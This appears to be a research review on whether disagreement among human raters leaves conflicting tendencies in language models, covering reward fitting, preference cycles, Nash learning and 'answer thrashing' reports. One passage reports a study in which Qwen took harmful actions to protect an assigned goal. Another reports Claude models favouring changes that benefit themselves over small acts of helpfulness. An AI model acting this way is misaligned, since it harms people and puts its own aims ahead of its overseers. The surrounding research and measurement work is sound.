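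Disagreement among raters would have to produce dispositions in the model's weights, and characters set up in a prompt may be a poor guide to those. The evidence is mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe from the ordinary model transferred to versions that other researchers had trained to have particular characters. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, there was almost no transfer in either direction (correlations of −0.10 and +0.05), and the vector failed to steer Qwen's choices. Larger models, or more thorough training, may keep opposed preferences more separate.

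In each of these tests, the model played one character, and the probe's readings followed that character's preferences. Nobody measured whether the Assistant's preferences remained active in the background and counteracted the character's, so even the strongest of these results don't show competing drives active at the same time.

The probe would be poor at detecting such resistance because it gives only one number for each task. Gilg and colleagues gave models instructions such as "You love cheese; you find math tedious" and then offered them math problems about cheese. Changes in the probe's reading had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in the models' choices, so the probe tracked how the models resolved the opposing considerations. A reading near zero could reflect either conflict or indifference, as could a gap of zero between two reward scores.

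### Building the switch on purpose

Developers can also design a model to switch. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe a method that infers a person's type from a few of their comparisons. One network, the encoder, turns these comparisons into a probability distribution over a hidden variable *z*, which stands for whatever makes this person's preferences different from other people's. The reward model then takes *z* as an additional input:

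$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,z)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,z)-r(x,y_2,z)\big)$$

Training rewards the system for predicting the person's choices and penalizes it for moving its estimate of *z* far from the default for someone with no recorded choices. The method requires several comparisons from each rater but no demographic information. A policy trained for many values of *z* can then give different users different answers to the same prompt.

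A few comparisons can be far more informative than an incidental cue. Suppose two equally large groups have opposite preferences, and people follow their group's preference 80% of the time. One comparison makes us 80% sure which group someone belongs to, and three that agree make us more than 98% sure. On datasets with conflicting preferences, Poddar and colleagues report improvements of 10% to 25% over earlier methods in predicting users' preferences.

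Once *z* is fixed, the model has one set of scores to follow, so a disagreement between raters about taste produces separate, consistent answers. A sycophantic model makes a cruder version of the same inference, without the user's knowledge and on questions where the user's type shouldn't affect the answer.

### When the cues point both ways

A model that switches dispositions in response to a clear cue isn't in internal conflict, because only one disposition needs to be active at a time. A model that is frank with published poets and gentle with beginners isn't necessarily more conflicted than a doctor who speaks differently to colleagues and patients. The difficult case is a prompt with opposing cues, such as one from a published poet who writes like a nervous beginner.

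If the publication alone implies a 60% chance of a frank rater, and an independent sign of nervousness alone implies a 60% chance of an encouraging one, the two cues cancel, and the ideal policy chooses between the replies as the reference policy would. If the nervousness implies only a 55% chance, the ideal policy gives the frank reply 89% of the time, assuming β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both replies equally often. Under the same assumptions, it gives each reply at least a tenth of the time only if the combined evidence puts the chance of a frank rater between 44.5% and 55.5%. Prompts that draw a mix of replies should therefore be uncommon, and small changes in their wording should change which reply the model usually gives.

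Indecision within that range is uncertainty about the user rather than conflict, because the ideal policy would be clear if the poet added that she wanted the harshest possible reading.

Fu and colleagues tested mixed cues by presenting models with users whose opinions didn't fit their identities. When a user described as a Committed Conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost 7 points to the right. One cue can evidently outweigh another. But Kimi had moved against users' opinions when given only the opinion, so both cues may have pushed it in the same direction. An average shift also can't show whether the outweighed cue still influenced the text.

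In another part of the study, the researchers gave five models a political character as well as information about the user. The effects were mostly additive. The model's character set a starting point, and the user's identity and opinion moved the answer by about the same amount from any starting point. A weighted sum would produce this pattern, which makes these models look more like the self-driving car's planner, trading comfort against speed, than like Miller's rat, held between food and shock. However, these results are averages over hundreds of commentaries, so a few that wavered or reversed might not show up.

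Marks and colleagues report one reply that does reverse itself. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself and apologized. Their best guess is that the model had contradictory beliefs about the Assistant, namely that it answers "No" to simple questions that look like tricks and that it knows arithmetic. They compare this to an actor given inconsistent directions. If they are right, this is closer to internal conflict than any of the political examples, since both tendencies affected a single reply. But nothing connects it to disagreement among raters, who probably all agree that 3 + 5 = 8.

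Prompts with mixed cues would be a good way to compare a model trained on opposed groups with one trained on unanimous labels. If a model is set to one disposition before it starts writing, its replies should be frank throughout or gentle throughout. If only the model trained on opposed groups switched between frank and gentle partway through its replies, context-switching would no longer be an adequate description.

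## Majority preferences that run in a circle

Three equal groups of raters can each rank answers A, B and C consistently while majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is the standard example of what voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer therefore wins one comparison and loses the other, both by two to one. Whichever answer a model gives, two-thirds of the raters would have preferred the same alternative. If disagreement among raters can make a model unstable, a cycle like this is a natural place to look for the instability.

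### The reward goes flat

Fitting a single reward removes the cycle. Each answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one alternative and one-third with the other, so all three have a Borda count of one half. The fitted scores are therefore equal, and training leaves the model's earlier behavior unchanged, as it does when raters divide evenly between two answers.

The flat reward predicts that every comparison will split 50–50, but each splits 67–33. No set of scores can get all three majorities right, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, ties aside, scores can match the direction of every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. The result doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry formula.

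The error may do little harm. If raters value their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, every answer is worth 1 on average, so a model loses no average utility by continuing to answer as it did before.

The tie breaks if the groups are even slightly unequal in size. Suppose they make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the raters. The majorities still run in a circle, with A beating B 70–30, B beating C 70–30, and C beating A 60–40. The fit now puts A about 0.13 points above B, and B the same distance above C. With β = 0.1, a model that was neutral before training gives A 75% of the time. With β = 0.01, it gives A almost always, although 60% of raters would prefer C.

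### Chasing the latest model

The cycle can reappear if developers train in rounds and compare each new model only with the one before. Suppose the first model always answers A, and each update switches to the answer that beats the current one. C beats A in two-thirds of comparisons, B beats C by the same margin, and A beats B, so the third update returns the model to its starting point. Each version beats its predecessor 67% of the time, which looks like steady progress to a developer who checks only that figure. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces the problem with this kind of self-play to the faulty assumption that a player who beats the previous version must also beat all the earlier ones.

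A reward model doesn't prevent this if developers refit it each round to the current model's answers. The reward above was flat because all pairs were equally common. But suppose the current model supplies both answers in each comparison, and produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. C then wins 62% of its comparisons, A 50% and B 38%. The new reward is highest for C, so the next model moves toward C.

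Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out when such training settles down. They study identity preference optimization, a method that maximizes an answer's win rate instead of a fitted score. In each round, the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w_t(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *w_t*(*y*) is the chance that *y* beats an answer from the current comparison pool. The weight β again sets the strength of the KL penalty, but its values aren't comparable with earlier ones because win rates have a narrower range than scores.

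Two other settings matter. The first, α, is how far the reference policy follows the latest model, from 0 if it stays fixed to 1 if developers replace it every round. The second, λ, is the share of the comparison pool that comes from the latest model. In a three-way cycle where each winner gets a share of ½ + *a*, and the fixed reference policy and the rest of the pool are uniform, the policy oscillates instead of settling if

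$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1$$

For the two-to-one cycle, *a* is 1/6. With a fixed reference policy and a pool drawn entirely from the latest model, the policy oscillates if β is below about 0.096. A second theorem guarantees that the policy settles from any starting point if β is above about 0.144.

Suppose the model starts by giving A half the time and B and C a quarter each. With β = 0.2, all three shares are within two percentage points of one third after three rounds. With β = 0.05, the swings grow until the model gives C 94% of the time in one round, B as often in the next and A as often in the one after that.

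Drawing half the pool from a fixed source halves the threshold for oscillation. Replacing the reference policy every round removes the threshold, so the policy oscillates however strong the penalty is. Chen, He and colleagues find similar behavior for DPO. When preferences don't run in a circle, the same aggressive settings tend to push the model toward a single answer.

They also simulated these updates on 118 cyclic sets of four answers. On average, the oscillation grew as the updates became more aggressive or as the reference policy followed the latest model more closely. The results varied widely from set to set, which is consistent with the theory. The simulations applied the formula to fixed answers, without training a language model.

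### Settling on a mixture

Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced, looks instead for a policy that no rival can beat. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates how often raters would choose the first. Training then treats alignment as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the answer that raters prefer:

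$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here *P*(π ≻ π′) is the chance that an answer from π beats one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can do better by changing alone. In the Condorcet example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer one-third of the time. Against a rival that always answers C, it wins one-third of the time when it gives A, wins two-thirds of the time when it gives B, and ties when it gives C. If a tie counts as half a win, its average win rate is one half.

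Without a KL penalty, this solution matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which chooses a winner by drawing from the unbeatable mixture. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes the rule as a target for alignment. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't affect the lottery, but adding a near-copy can, however close it is to the original.

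With equal groups and a neutral reference policy, the flat reward and the Nash equilibrium both give each answer a one-third share. The methods differ when the reference policy is biased. If it gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the flat reward keeps those shares, while Nash learning without a KL penalty still produces one third each. With a penalty, the equilibrium lies in between. At β = 0.1 it gives A 63%, B 7% and C 30%, with C ahead of B because C beats A, the answer the reference policy favors. At β = 0.01 the shares are 34%, 29% and 37%.

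The mixture doesn't measure how many people want each answer. When the groups make up 40%, 30% and 30%, the maximal lottery gives A 40%, B 20% and C 40%. B gets the smallest share because it loses heavily to A, while C loses just as heavily to B but beats A.

Nash learning does not always produce a mixture of answers either. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, leaving ties aside, the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when that answer beats every other by majority vote. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth. A mixture must contain at least three answers, so when raters split 51–49 between two answers, the policy always gives the majority's answer. Soft Preference Learning, by contrast, can give the minority's answer its share of the output.

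### What theorists have proved about reaching the equilibrium

Training may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Self-play methods repeatedly train a policy against its own earlier versions, and many guarantee only that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium. In the Condorcet example, a run that moves from A to C to B averages one third each, although every policy in the run strongly favors one answer. To use that average, developers would have to store all the versions and pick one at random for each reply.

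*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the guarantees for several methods. It measures a policy's distance from equilibrium by a gap, δ, which is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate against the policy exceeds 50%. A gap of 0.02 means no answer beats the policy more than 51% of the time.

| Method | Steps needed for a gap of δ grow like | Guarantee applies to the final policy |
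|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 1/δ² | No |
| MPO | 1/δ² | Yes |
| ONPO | 1/δ | No |
| EGPO | 1/δ | Yes |
| OMWU | log(1/δ) | Yes |

MPO needs about 100 times as many steps to make the gap ten times smaller, and EGPO needs about ten times as many, while optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU) needs only a fixed number of extra steps. OMWU damps the rotation by using a trial step in each round. It bases the trial step on the previous round's opponent, then goes back and takes the real step against the policy that the trial produced. When Chen, Zhou and colleagues ran OMWU on a three-way cycle, starting from a policy that almost always gave the same answer, it oscillated at first and then approached the equilibrium at a nearly steady rate.

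Their theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every possible answer some probability. Few real prompts can meet this condition, because the possible answers include gibberish that loses to everything and so gets zero probability in any equilibrium. The speed of convergence also depends on the particular preferences. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) cites a proof that OMWU's final policy can approach equilibrium arbitrarily slowly in the worst case. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested the method on artificial games with 10 or 100 answers but lacked the computing resources to try it on a language model. Three of the rival methods (SPPO, MPO and ONPO) failed to converge in those games, perhaps because the researchers limited the number of inner steps per update.

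A KL penalty makes the problem easier because, as Halpern and colleagues report, the penalized game always has exactly one equilibrium. But a method that relies on the penalty converges to that equilibrium, which can differ from the original game's, as the mixture of 63%, 7% and 30% does.

### How often cycles occur

These results matter in practice only if majorities of raters form cycles over a model's answers. A dataset with one pair of answers per prompt can't contain a cycle, and the available figures measure related quantities, not the cycles themselves.

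Liu, Long and colleagues simulated populations by choosing at random what share of people hold each of the six possible rankings of three answers. About 6% of these populations produced a cycle. They also prove that with three or more raters, the chance of a cycle somewhere among *n* answers approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. The chance that one answer beats all the others falls toward zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* when there are three raters.

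These theorems are weaker evidence about real populations than they seem. They assume that every rater draws a ranking at random from the same distribution, in which better answers tend to come first but none is too far ahead of the rest. In a very large population of such raters, the win rates would fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and there would be no cycles unless answers were tied. The cycles in the theorems come from the small number of raters. When there are thousands of answers, a cycle may also involve only poor ones.

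*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports that AI judges' preferences among three answers formed a cycle 4.7% of the time for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge choosing at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Each reported figure measures how often a single judge contradicts itself, so it doesn't show how often a group's majority preferences form a cycle when each person's preferences are consistent.

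Researchers who need cyclic data usually construct it. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) used responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and selected cases where A was more honest than B, B more helpful than C, and C more honest than A. The four resulting test sets have 216 to 363 cases each. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses the same source of ratings to train preference models that can represent cycles. When a fourth answer beat all three in the cycle, the models first learned that it was best, reaching 75% accuracy, and learned the cycle later.

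The 118 cyclic sets that Chen, He and colleagues used came from human ratings, but the researchers chose at random which quality to compare each pair of answers on. They kept 4,924 other sets with a strongly consistent order, so cycles made up only about 2% of the total, even though the standard of comparison changed from pair to pair. A rater who weighed all the qualities together might never produce a cycle, so 2% isn't an estimate of how often raters' overall preferences are cyclic.

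A direct measurement would need many people to compare all three pairs among three answers to the same prompt. It would also have to allow for cycles that arise by chance. If raters were indifferent and an odd number of them judged each pair, their majority votes would form a cycle in a quarter of cases.

### Why RLHF may work despite the paradoxes

RLHF breaks several rules that voting theorists expect a fair method to follow. It can rank an answer second even though that answer beats every other by majority vote, as happened to A in the example with groups of 60%, 30% and 10%. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why the method still performs well.

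Xiao and colleagues attribute this to developers usually having only one person label each comparison. Every pair then has a win rate of 0 or 1, so the fit ranks answers by the number of rivals they beat, as it does with majority labels. An answer that beats all the others in the labels comes first. They call this benefit "largely incidental" because developers use one label per pair to save money. They recommend that developers who collect several labels train on the majority's choice, which restores the guarantee.

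The guarantee applies to the winner in the labels, which may differ from the winner in the population. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and 60% prefer A to C. If a different random person labels each pair, A wins both comparisons only 36% of the time. In the Condorcet example, three single labels form a cycle a third of the time and otherwise produce a clear winner, although the population has none. A reward model pools evidence from similar prompts, which should correct some of these sampling errors, but pooling makes the fit depend again on how large the majorities are.

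Oko and colleagues' analysis of average utility better explains RLHF's success, because it doesn't require RLHF to find a majority winner.

### Oscillation, randomness and conflict

Cycles can make training oscillate, with the preferred answer changing from one version of the model to the next. In the example with β = 0.05, each version gives one answer about 94% of the time and shows no sign of indecision. Someone who asked each new release the same question might get C, then B, then A. The released model's answer would depend on when the developers stopped training.

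If developers use Nash learning or a similar method, cycles can also produce a finished model that answers at random, giving different answers to the same question with the same weights. But its output doesn't show that there was a cycle, because indifferent raters and a neutral reference policy would also lead the model to give each of the three answers a third of the time.

The theory of cycles does not imply that a model is in conflict while answering. The closest resemblance to such conflict is in how the reward becomes flat. Comparisons with B push A's score up and comparisons with C push it down by the same amount, much like the opposing pulls on Miller's rat. But these forces act on the model's parameters during training and cancel there, before any user asks a question, so the finished network may contain neither of them.

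Oscillating training might still make internal conflict possible. Each round strengthens a tendency toward a different answer, and the next round may suppress that tendency without erasing it. This is plausible because Dierking and colleagues found that brief training could restore a view their models had apparently lost. The suppressed tendencies would conflict only if two of them became active in the same reply.

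A model could also learn the cyclic comparisons and use them when it revises a draft. Within one reply, it might replace A with C, C with B, and B with A, as training did over three rounds. A single inconsistent rule for comparing drafts could cause this, even though it would look like conflict.

Some finished models have cyclic preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether inconsistencies in models' choices are only random variation around a single ranking. In every combination of model and dataset, the choices were significantly more cyclic than such variation would produce. A model that used several rankings might behave this way, as a committee can, but the rankings need not conflict inside the model, which could use one at a time or combine them by a fixed rule.

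The study examined finished models, so it doesn't show whether cycles among raters caused the cycles in the models' choices. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on votes from three groups like those in the Condorcet example, and another on the same pairs with random votes. Both datasets lead to the same reward for every option. If only the first copy later made cyclic choices or reversed itself within a reply, the raters' cycle would have affected the model in a way the rewards don't reflect.

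## Signs of conflict in trained models

Researchers can first look for conflicting tendencies in a trained model, then ask whether disagreement among raters caused them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that set two values against each other and record which one the model favors. A model applying a fixed tradeoff would also favor one value, so the outcome alone doesn't show conflict. A behavior seen during the training of Claude models, in which a model works out one answer but keeps writing another, comes much closer to showing it.

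### Reading a tradeoff from a model's activity

When a user asks how to remove a wasp nest without professional help, helpfulness favors giving instructions and harmlessness favors advising against it. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity predicts which value its response will favor, and whether conflicts between different values share one underlying scale. They wrote 379 requests that each set two of ten values against each other. In most tests, they added an instruction saying which value to put first. An AI judge scored each response from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value, and Che and Wu tried to predict the difference between the two scores.

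For each pair of values, they found the direction in the model's activity that best predicted the outcome. They then found an axis that these directions roughly share. Let *z* be the position of the model's activity along that axis for a given request and reply. Each value *i* has a fixed number λ_i, called its loading, and the predicted lead of value *i* over value *j* is

$$m_{ij}=(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)\,z$$

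Suppose the loadings are 0.5 for harmlessness, 0.3 for privacy and −0.4 for helpfulness. If *z* is 2, harmlessness leads helpfulness by 1.8 and privacy leads it by 1.4. The formula also implies that harmlessness leads privacy by 0.4, even if the researchers never fitted it to a conflict between those two. Che and Wu used real loadings this way to predict the labels they had held back for some pairs.

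In five models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and Phi-4), the predictions had an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. They were best when one of the values was helpfulness or autonomy, and weaker for pairs of protective values, such as honesty and privacy. When the researchers also used labels from the pair itself, they could predict the outcome in the Qwen models before the reply began, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that used only the text.

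The axis also affects behavior. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers fixed the model's activity at a high or low point along the axis while it wrote. This moved the difference between the judge's two scores by an average of 42.8 points across the eight pairs they tested. Random directions moved it by 3.2 points, and directions fitted to each pair moved it by 59.0.

These results fit a learned weighting, because the model's state before the first word already largely predicts which value will win, and changing one number changes the result. But the method would produce much the same results for a model in conflict. With a single axis, the support for each value is the same *z* multiplied by a different constant, so the method can't detect two strong supports that vary independently. A *z* near zero could therefore mean indifference or conflict, as with the preference probe that Gilg and colleagues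 used.

The axis mainly separates helpfulness and autonomy from the protective values. Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, like the pooled HH-RLHF data, might produce such an axis, but so might any training that teaches a model to be careful. Che and Wu studied finished models and didn't vary the raters.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested more directly whether two considerations add up. They gave Qwen2.5-32B a goal that it could preserve only by doing something harmful. In separate questions, they asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms would be worse to commit. They used the answers to build a scale of goal importance and a scale of harm severity. The scales matched the direction of the model's choices for 99% of goal pairs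 and 98% of harm pairs.

They then predicted how strongly the model would favor harm over refusal by adding a term for the goal's importance to a term for the harm's severity. The formula explained more than half of the variation across conflicts they hadn't used to fit it. A more important goal pushed the model toward harm by about the same amount whatever the harm was.

Additive effects would appear in a self-driving car's planner, but also in Miller's rat, whose net pull is one tendency minus another. Additivity is therefore evidence that both considerations affect the model's choice, but it doesn't settle whether the losing one still affects the output afterward.

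Jaipersaud and Creager also show why a low rate of harmful action can be misleading. The rate is the chance that the model resolves the conflict, multiplied by the chance that it chooses harm when it does. A rate of 10% could come from a model that always decides and chooses harm one time in ten, or from one that decides a fifth of the time and chooses harm in half of those cases. When the model had to act over several steps in a simulated workplace, low rates came mostly from runs in which it never reached a decision.

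The rate fell further the more the model had to find out for itself, so many of these runs may have ended before the model understood that it faced a choice. Such a run might look like a rat stuck halfway down the alley without involving the same conflict.

### Changing the role or the wording

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic human values in a circle, placing values that tend to oppose each other on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, or self-direction and security. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) turned 12 opposed pairs from this circle into 1,440 questions about public, professional and personal life. They asked ten models these questions, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and had GPT-4o score how far each reply supported each value. They also gave the models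 a standard 40-item questionnaire that describes values in the abstract.

The models' priorities in concrete cases differed from their questionnaire answers. Tradition and benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) rose in all ten models, tradition by an average of 0.78 points on a six-point scale and benevolence by 0.64. Conformity fell by an average of 0.99 points across the ten models, with decreases in nine of them. Universalism, or concern for everyone, fell in eight.

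The difference between a model's questionnaire answers and its choices in dilemmas might mean that it states one set of values and acts on another, as a person in conflict might. It could also reflect the form of the tests. The questionnaire covers one value at a time, so a model can endorse all of them, whereas in a dilemma it has to give something up. A single fixed weighting of values could produce both results if the dilemmas included reasons that the abstract descriptions lacked.

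Assigned roles had a more regular effect. In a dilemma about a government plan for total surveillance to prevent terrorism, a model's answers favored security when it was asked to argue as a security official and privacy when it was asked to argue as a civil-rights activist. In 93 of the 100 pairings of ten models with ten values, support for the value was highest in the role that favored it, lower with no role, and lowest in the role that opposed it.

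Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compare a model to a quantum system that holds many possible priorities at once until a context selects one. Their data support the claim that context selects priorities, but not that the unselected ones are active beforehand. Context-switching, in which a model simply does what its role requires, would give the same results, and the instruction to play a role is an unusually explicit cue to switch.

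Small changes in wording can reverse a model's moral judgments even when its assigned role stays the same. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested Mistral-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, all small models by current standards. They told each model to reason as a deontologist, who judges acts by rules, a utilitarian, who judges them by outcomes, or a virtue ethicist, who judges them by character. For each scenario and role, they asked three differently worded questions. They then translated the answers into formal logic, using AI agents and human annotators, and checked each pair for contradictions.

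Contradiction rates ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the scenario and the school. Three answers give only three pairs, so one answer that contradicts the other two produces a rate of 67% for that scenario. The rewordings changed the moral tension slightly as well as the style, so some changes of verdict may have been reasonable responses to a changed question.

This result fits sensitivity to wording better than internal conflict, since the wording may select a single disposition that produces each reply. If rater disagreement caused the contradictions, they should be more common on questions that divided the raters than on equally difficult questions that didn't. Nokhiz and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no data on raters.

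Larger models can be much steadier. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on its tests of the model, describes asking Claude models to choose between two outcomes. One was a change that a model had suggested for its own benefit, such as a way to form lasting relationships. The other was a small success at being helpful or avoiding harm. The researchers asked each question 30 times, varying the wording and order. Mythos Preview departed from its usual answer 8% of the time, and every model tested did so less than 24% of the time.

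Changing the meaning of the question had a far larger effect. Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the change that would benefit models over a minor act of helpfulness 47% of the time when the question was neutral. This rose to 80% when the question said it came from the company's model welfare team, and to 90% when a note added that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. We would expect steady answers under each framing and large shifts between framings if the model uses the framing as evidence about what to say. If a model had two evenly matched drives, minor changes of wording should also easily change its answers, but they mostly didn't in these models.

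### Preferences that don't act as incentives

Two preferences can conflict as drives only if each can move the model to do something. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences that models state in questionnaires can do this. They had seven models choose repeatedly between outcomes in four areas, such as government policies or saving the lives of people from various countries. A single ranking for each model and area predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the preferences were highly consistent.

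They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate texts from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. In one version, the outcome was near the top of that model's own ranking, and in the other it was near the bottom. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

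| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, rather than low | 51.2% |
| Explicit urging to do well, rather than none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, rather than "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, rather than no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure, from 8,400 pairs of entries, is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, with a margin of about two and a half points either way. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Promising a harmful outcome did change the models' writing, even though they had the same reason to doubt that the sponsor existed, so such doubt probably doesn't explain the first figure.

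The experiment makes conflicting stated preferences weaker evidence of conflicting drives. We might call it a conflict when a model ranks two incompatible outcomes highly, but neither outcome seems to make the model try harder. The preferences may only be dispositions to answer questions in a certain way.

The results for harmful outcomes are more relevant to the question of conflict. Even after the researchers removed outright refusals, these entries were worse than those with no stated outcome. Perhaps a tendency to complete the task and a reluctance to help a harmful cause both affected the same entry. A poorer entry could also be a compromise between writing well and not writing at all, or the mention of harm might have made the model write worse for some other reason. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by checking whether the entries alternate between good and bad passages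 or are uniformly mediocre.

Eleos AI Research, an organization that studies AI welfare, found a similar gap in its independent assessment of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic summarizes in the card. Among harmless tasks, the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to report a preference for creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

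Eleos also asked Mythos Preview to write upbeat corporate prose. The model complied without protest when instructed. When told that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks, though not other mundane ones. This is close to the suppression test for conflict, because removing the reason to comply revealed a tendency to avoid the task. But the model's replies showed no sign of that tendency when it followed the instruction, so a fixed tradeoff between following instructions and avoiding the task explains the result equally well.

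These findings are compatible with Jaipersaud and Creager's report that Qwen's one-word choice between harm and refusal predicted its next action almost perfectly. In their experiment, the model was carrying out the choice it had just made. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a preference about one thing would affect effort on another, which is a much stronger requirement.

### A model that computed 24 and wrote 48

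Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a behavior called "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning alternates between two answers. In the card's main example, the model was calculating the area of a triangle. It correctly reduced the problem to −½*S* = −12, which gives *S* = 24, but wrote 48. It flagged the error, recalculated 24 and wrote 48 again. "I keep writing 48 by accident," it wrote, and later, "I think a demon has possessed me." In its final reply, it derived 24 again and, on the next line, gave the area as 48.

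The training data incorrectly gave 48 as the answer to this problem, so training had rewarded the model more for writing 48 than for writing 24. Anthropic reports that thrashing often occurred on problems with incorrect labels, and that a similar pattern had appeared in Claude Opus 4.5. It concludes that the label on this problem "seems to have set up a conflict" between an answer the model had learned and its reasoning at the time.

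The researchers used two tools to look for the absorbed answer inside the model. The first, an attribution graph, shows which internal features contributed to a particular word of output. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to appear with a recognizable topic or action. The graph traced the written 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. The second tool, an activation oracle, uses a language model to describe another model's activity in words. Applied to a word in the problem statement, it produced descriptions such as "the standard answer is 48".

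The wrong answer was therefore available before any calculation began. Once a text contains 48 several times, another 48 becomes more likely, so a model could get stuck repeating the error even if training left it with no lasting tendency to give that answer. This repetition may have prolonged the episode, but it can't explain a feature that was active before the first 48 appeared.

The researchers also found emotion-related features that were active during thrashing: one for panic and anxiety, one for apologetic remarks about mistyping, and, in some episodes, one for frustration. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no expressed distress, and Anthropic estimates that it played a real part in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. The frustration feature was also active when the model kept reducing a difficult integral to the statement that *I*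 equals *I*. In that case the model had a single aim it couldn't achieve and no rival answer, so these features are a sign of difficulty in general, which may or may not involve conflict.

When interviewers asked Opus 4.6 about thrashing, one instance described it as "a conflict between what you compute and what you're compelled to do". The description is apt, but it is much weaker evidence than the traced feature, because some of the interviewed instances had read drafts of the system card, and a model can produce such a sentence from its knowledge of how people describe compulsion.

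Anthropic didn't see distress of this kind in ordinary trial use and doesn't expect to see it often outside training. The internal tracing covered only one transcript. Researchers could also suppress the "say 48" feature and check whether the model then writes 24 without difficulty.

### Later figures on thrashing

The system card for Mythos Preview reports that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. These figures imply a rate of about 0.03% for Opus 4.6, or one transcript in 3,000. The model usually recovered and gave a correct reply, but it occasionally gave up and returned something empty, such as a blank list.

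Anthropic also revised its explanation, because thrashing sometimes occurred without wrong labels, on things like variable names in code. *Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of the card, transcribes one such case, in which the model kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault" instead of the intended "UseDefaultIfEmpty". Anthropic now suggests in the card that the broader cause is memorization, which can make a sequence strong enough to override the intended output. Rewarding a wrong answer is one way this can happen, and frequent repetition in the training text may be another.

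This revision weakens the case that reward causes thrashing in general. It doesn't affect the triangle problem, where the researchers knew that the label was wrong and that training had rewarded it.

For Mythos Preview, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over 40 episodes. Patterns associated with stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, so the rise wasn't just a response to pages of capital letters. These patterns stayed high during the loop and returned to normal when the model recovered, while patterns associated with calm and contentment did the reverse. But Anthropic warns that these patterns represent emotion concepts for any character in a text, including the user, and doesn't treat them as evidence about experience. Like the panic feature, such patterns also appear when a single aim is blocked. In another test, a tool that Mythos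 Preview needed returned nothing, and the pattern for desperation grew gradually over 847 attempts to use it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 expressed distress slightly less often during post-training than other recent models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the welfare assessment of Mythos 5.1's successor. Distress is a broader category than thrashing, so neither statement shows whether thrashing has become rarer since Mythos Preview.

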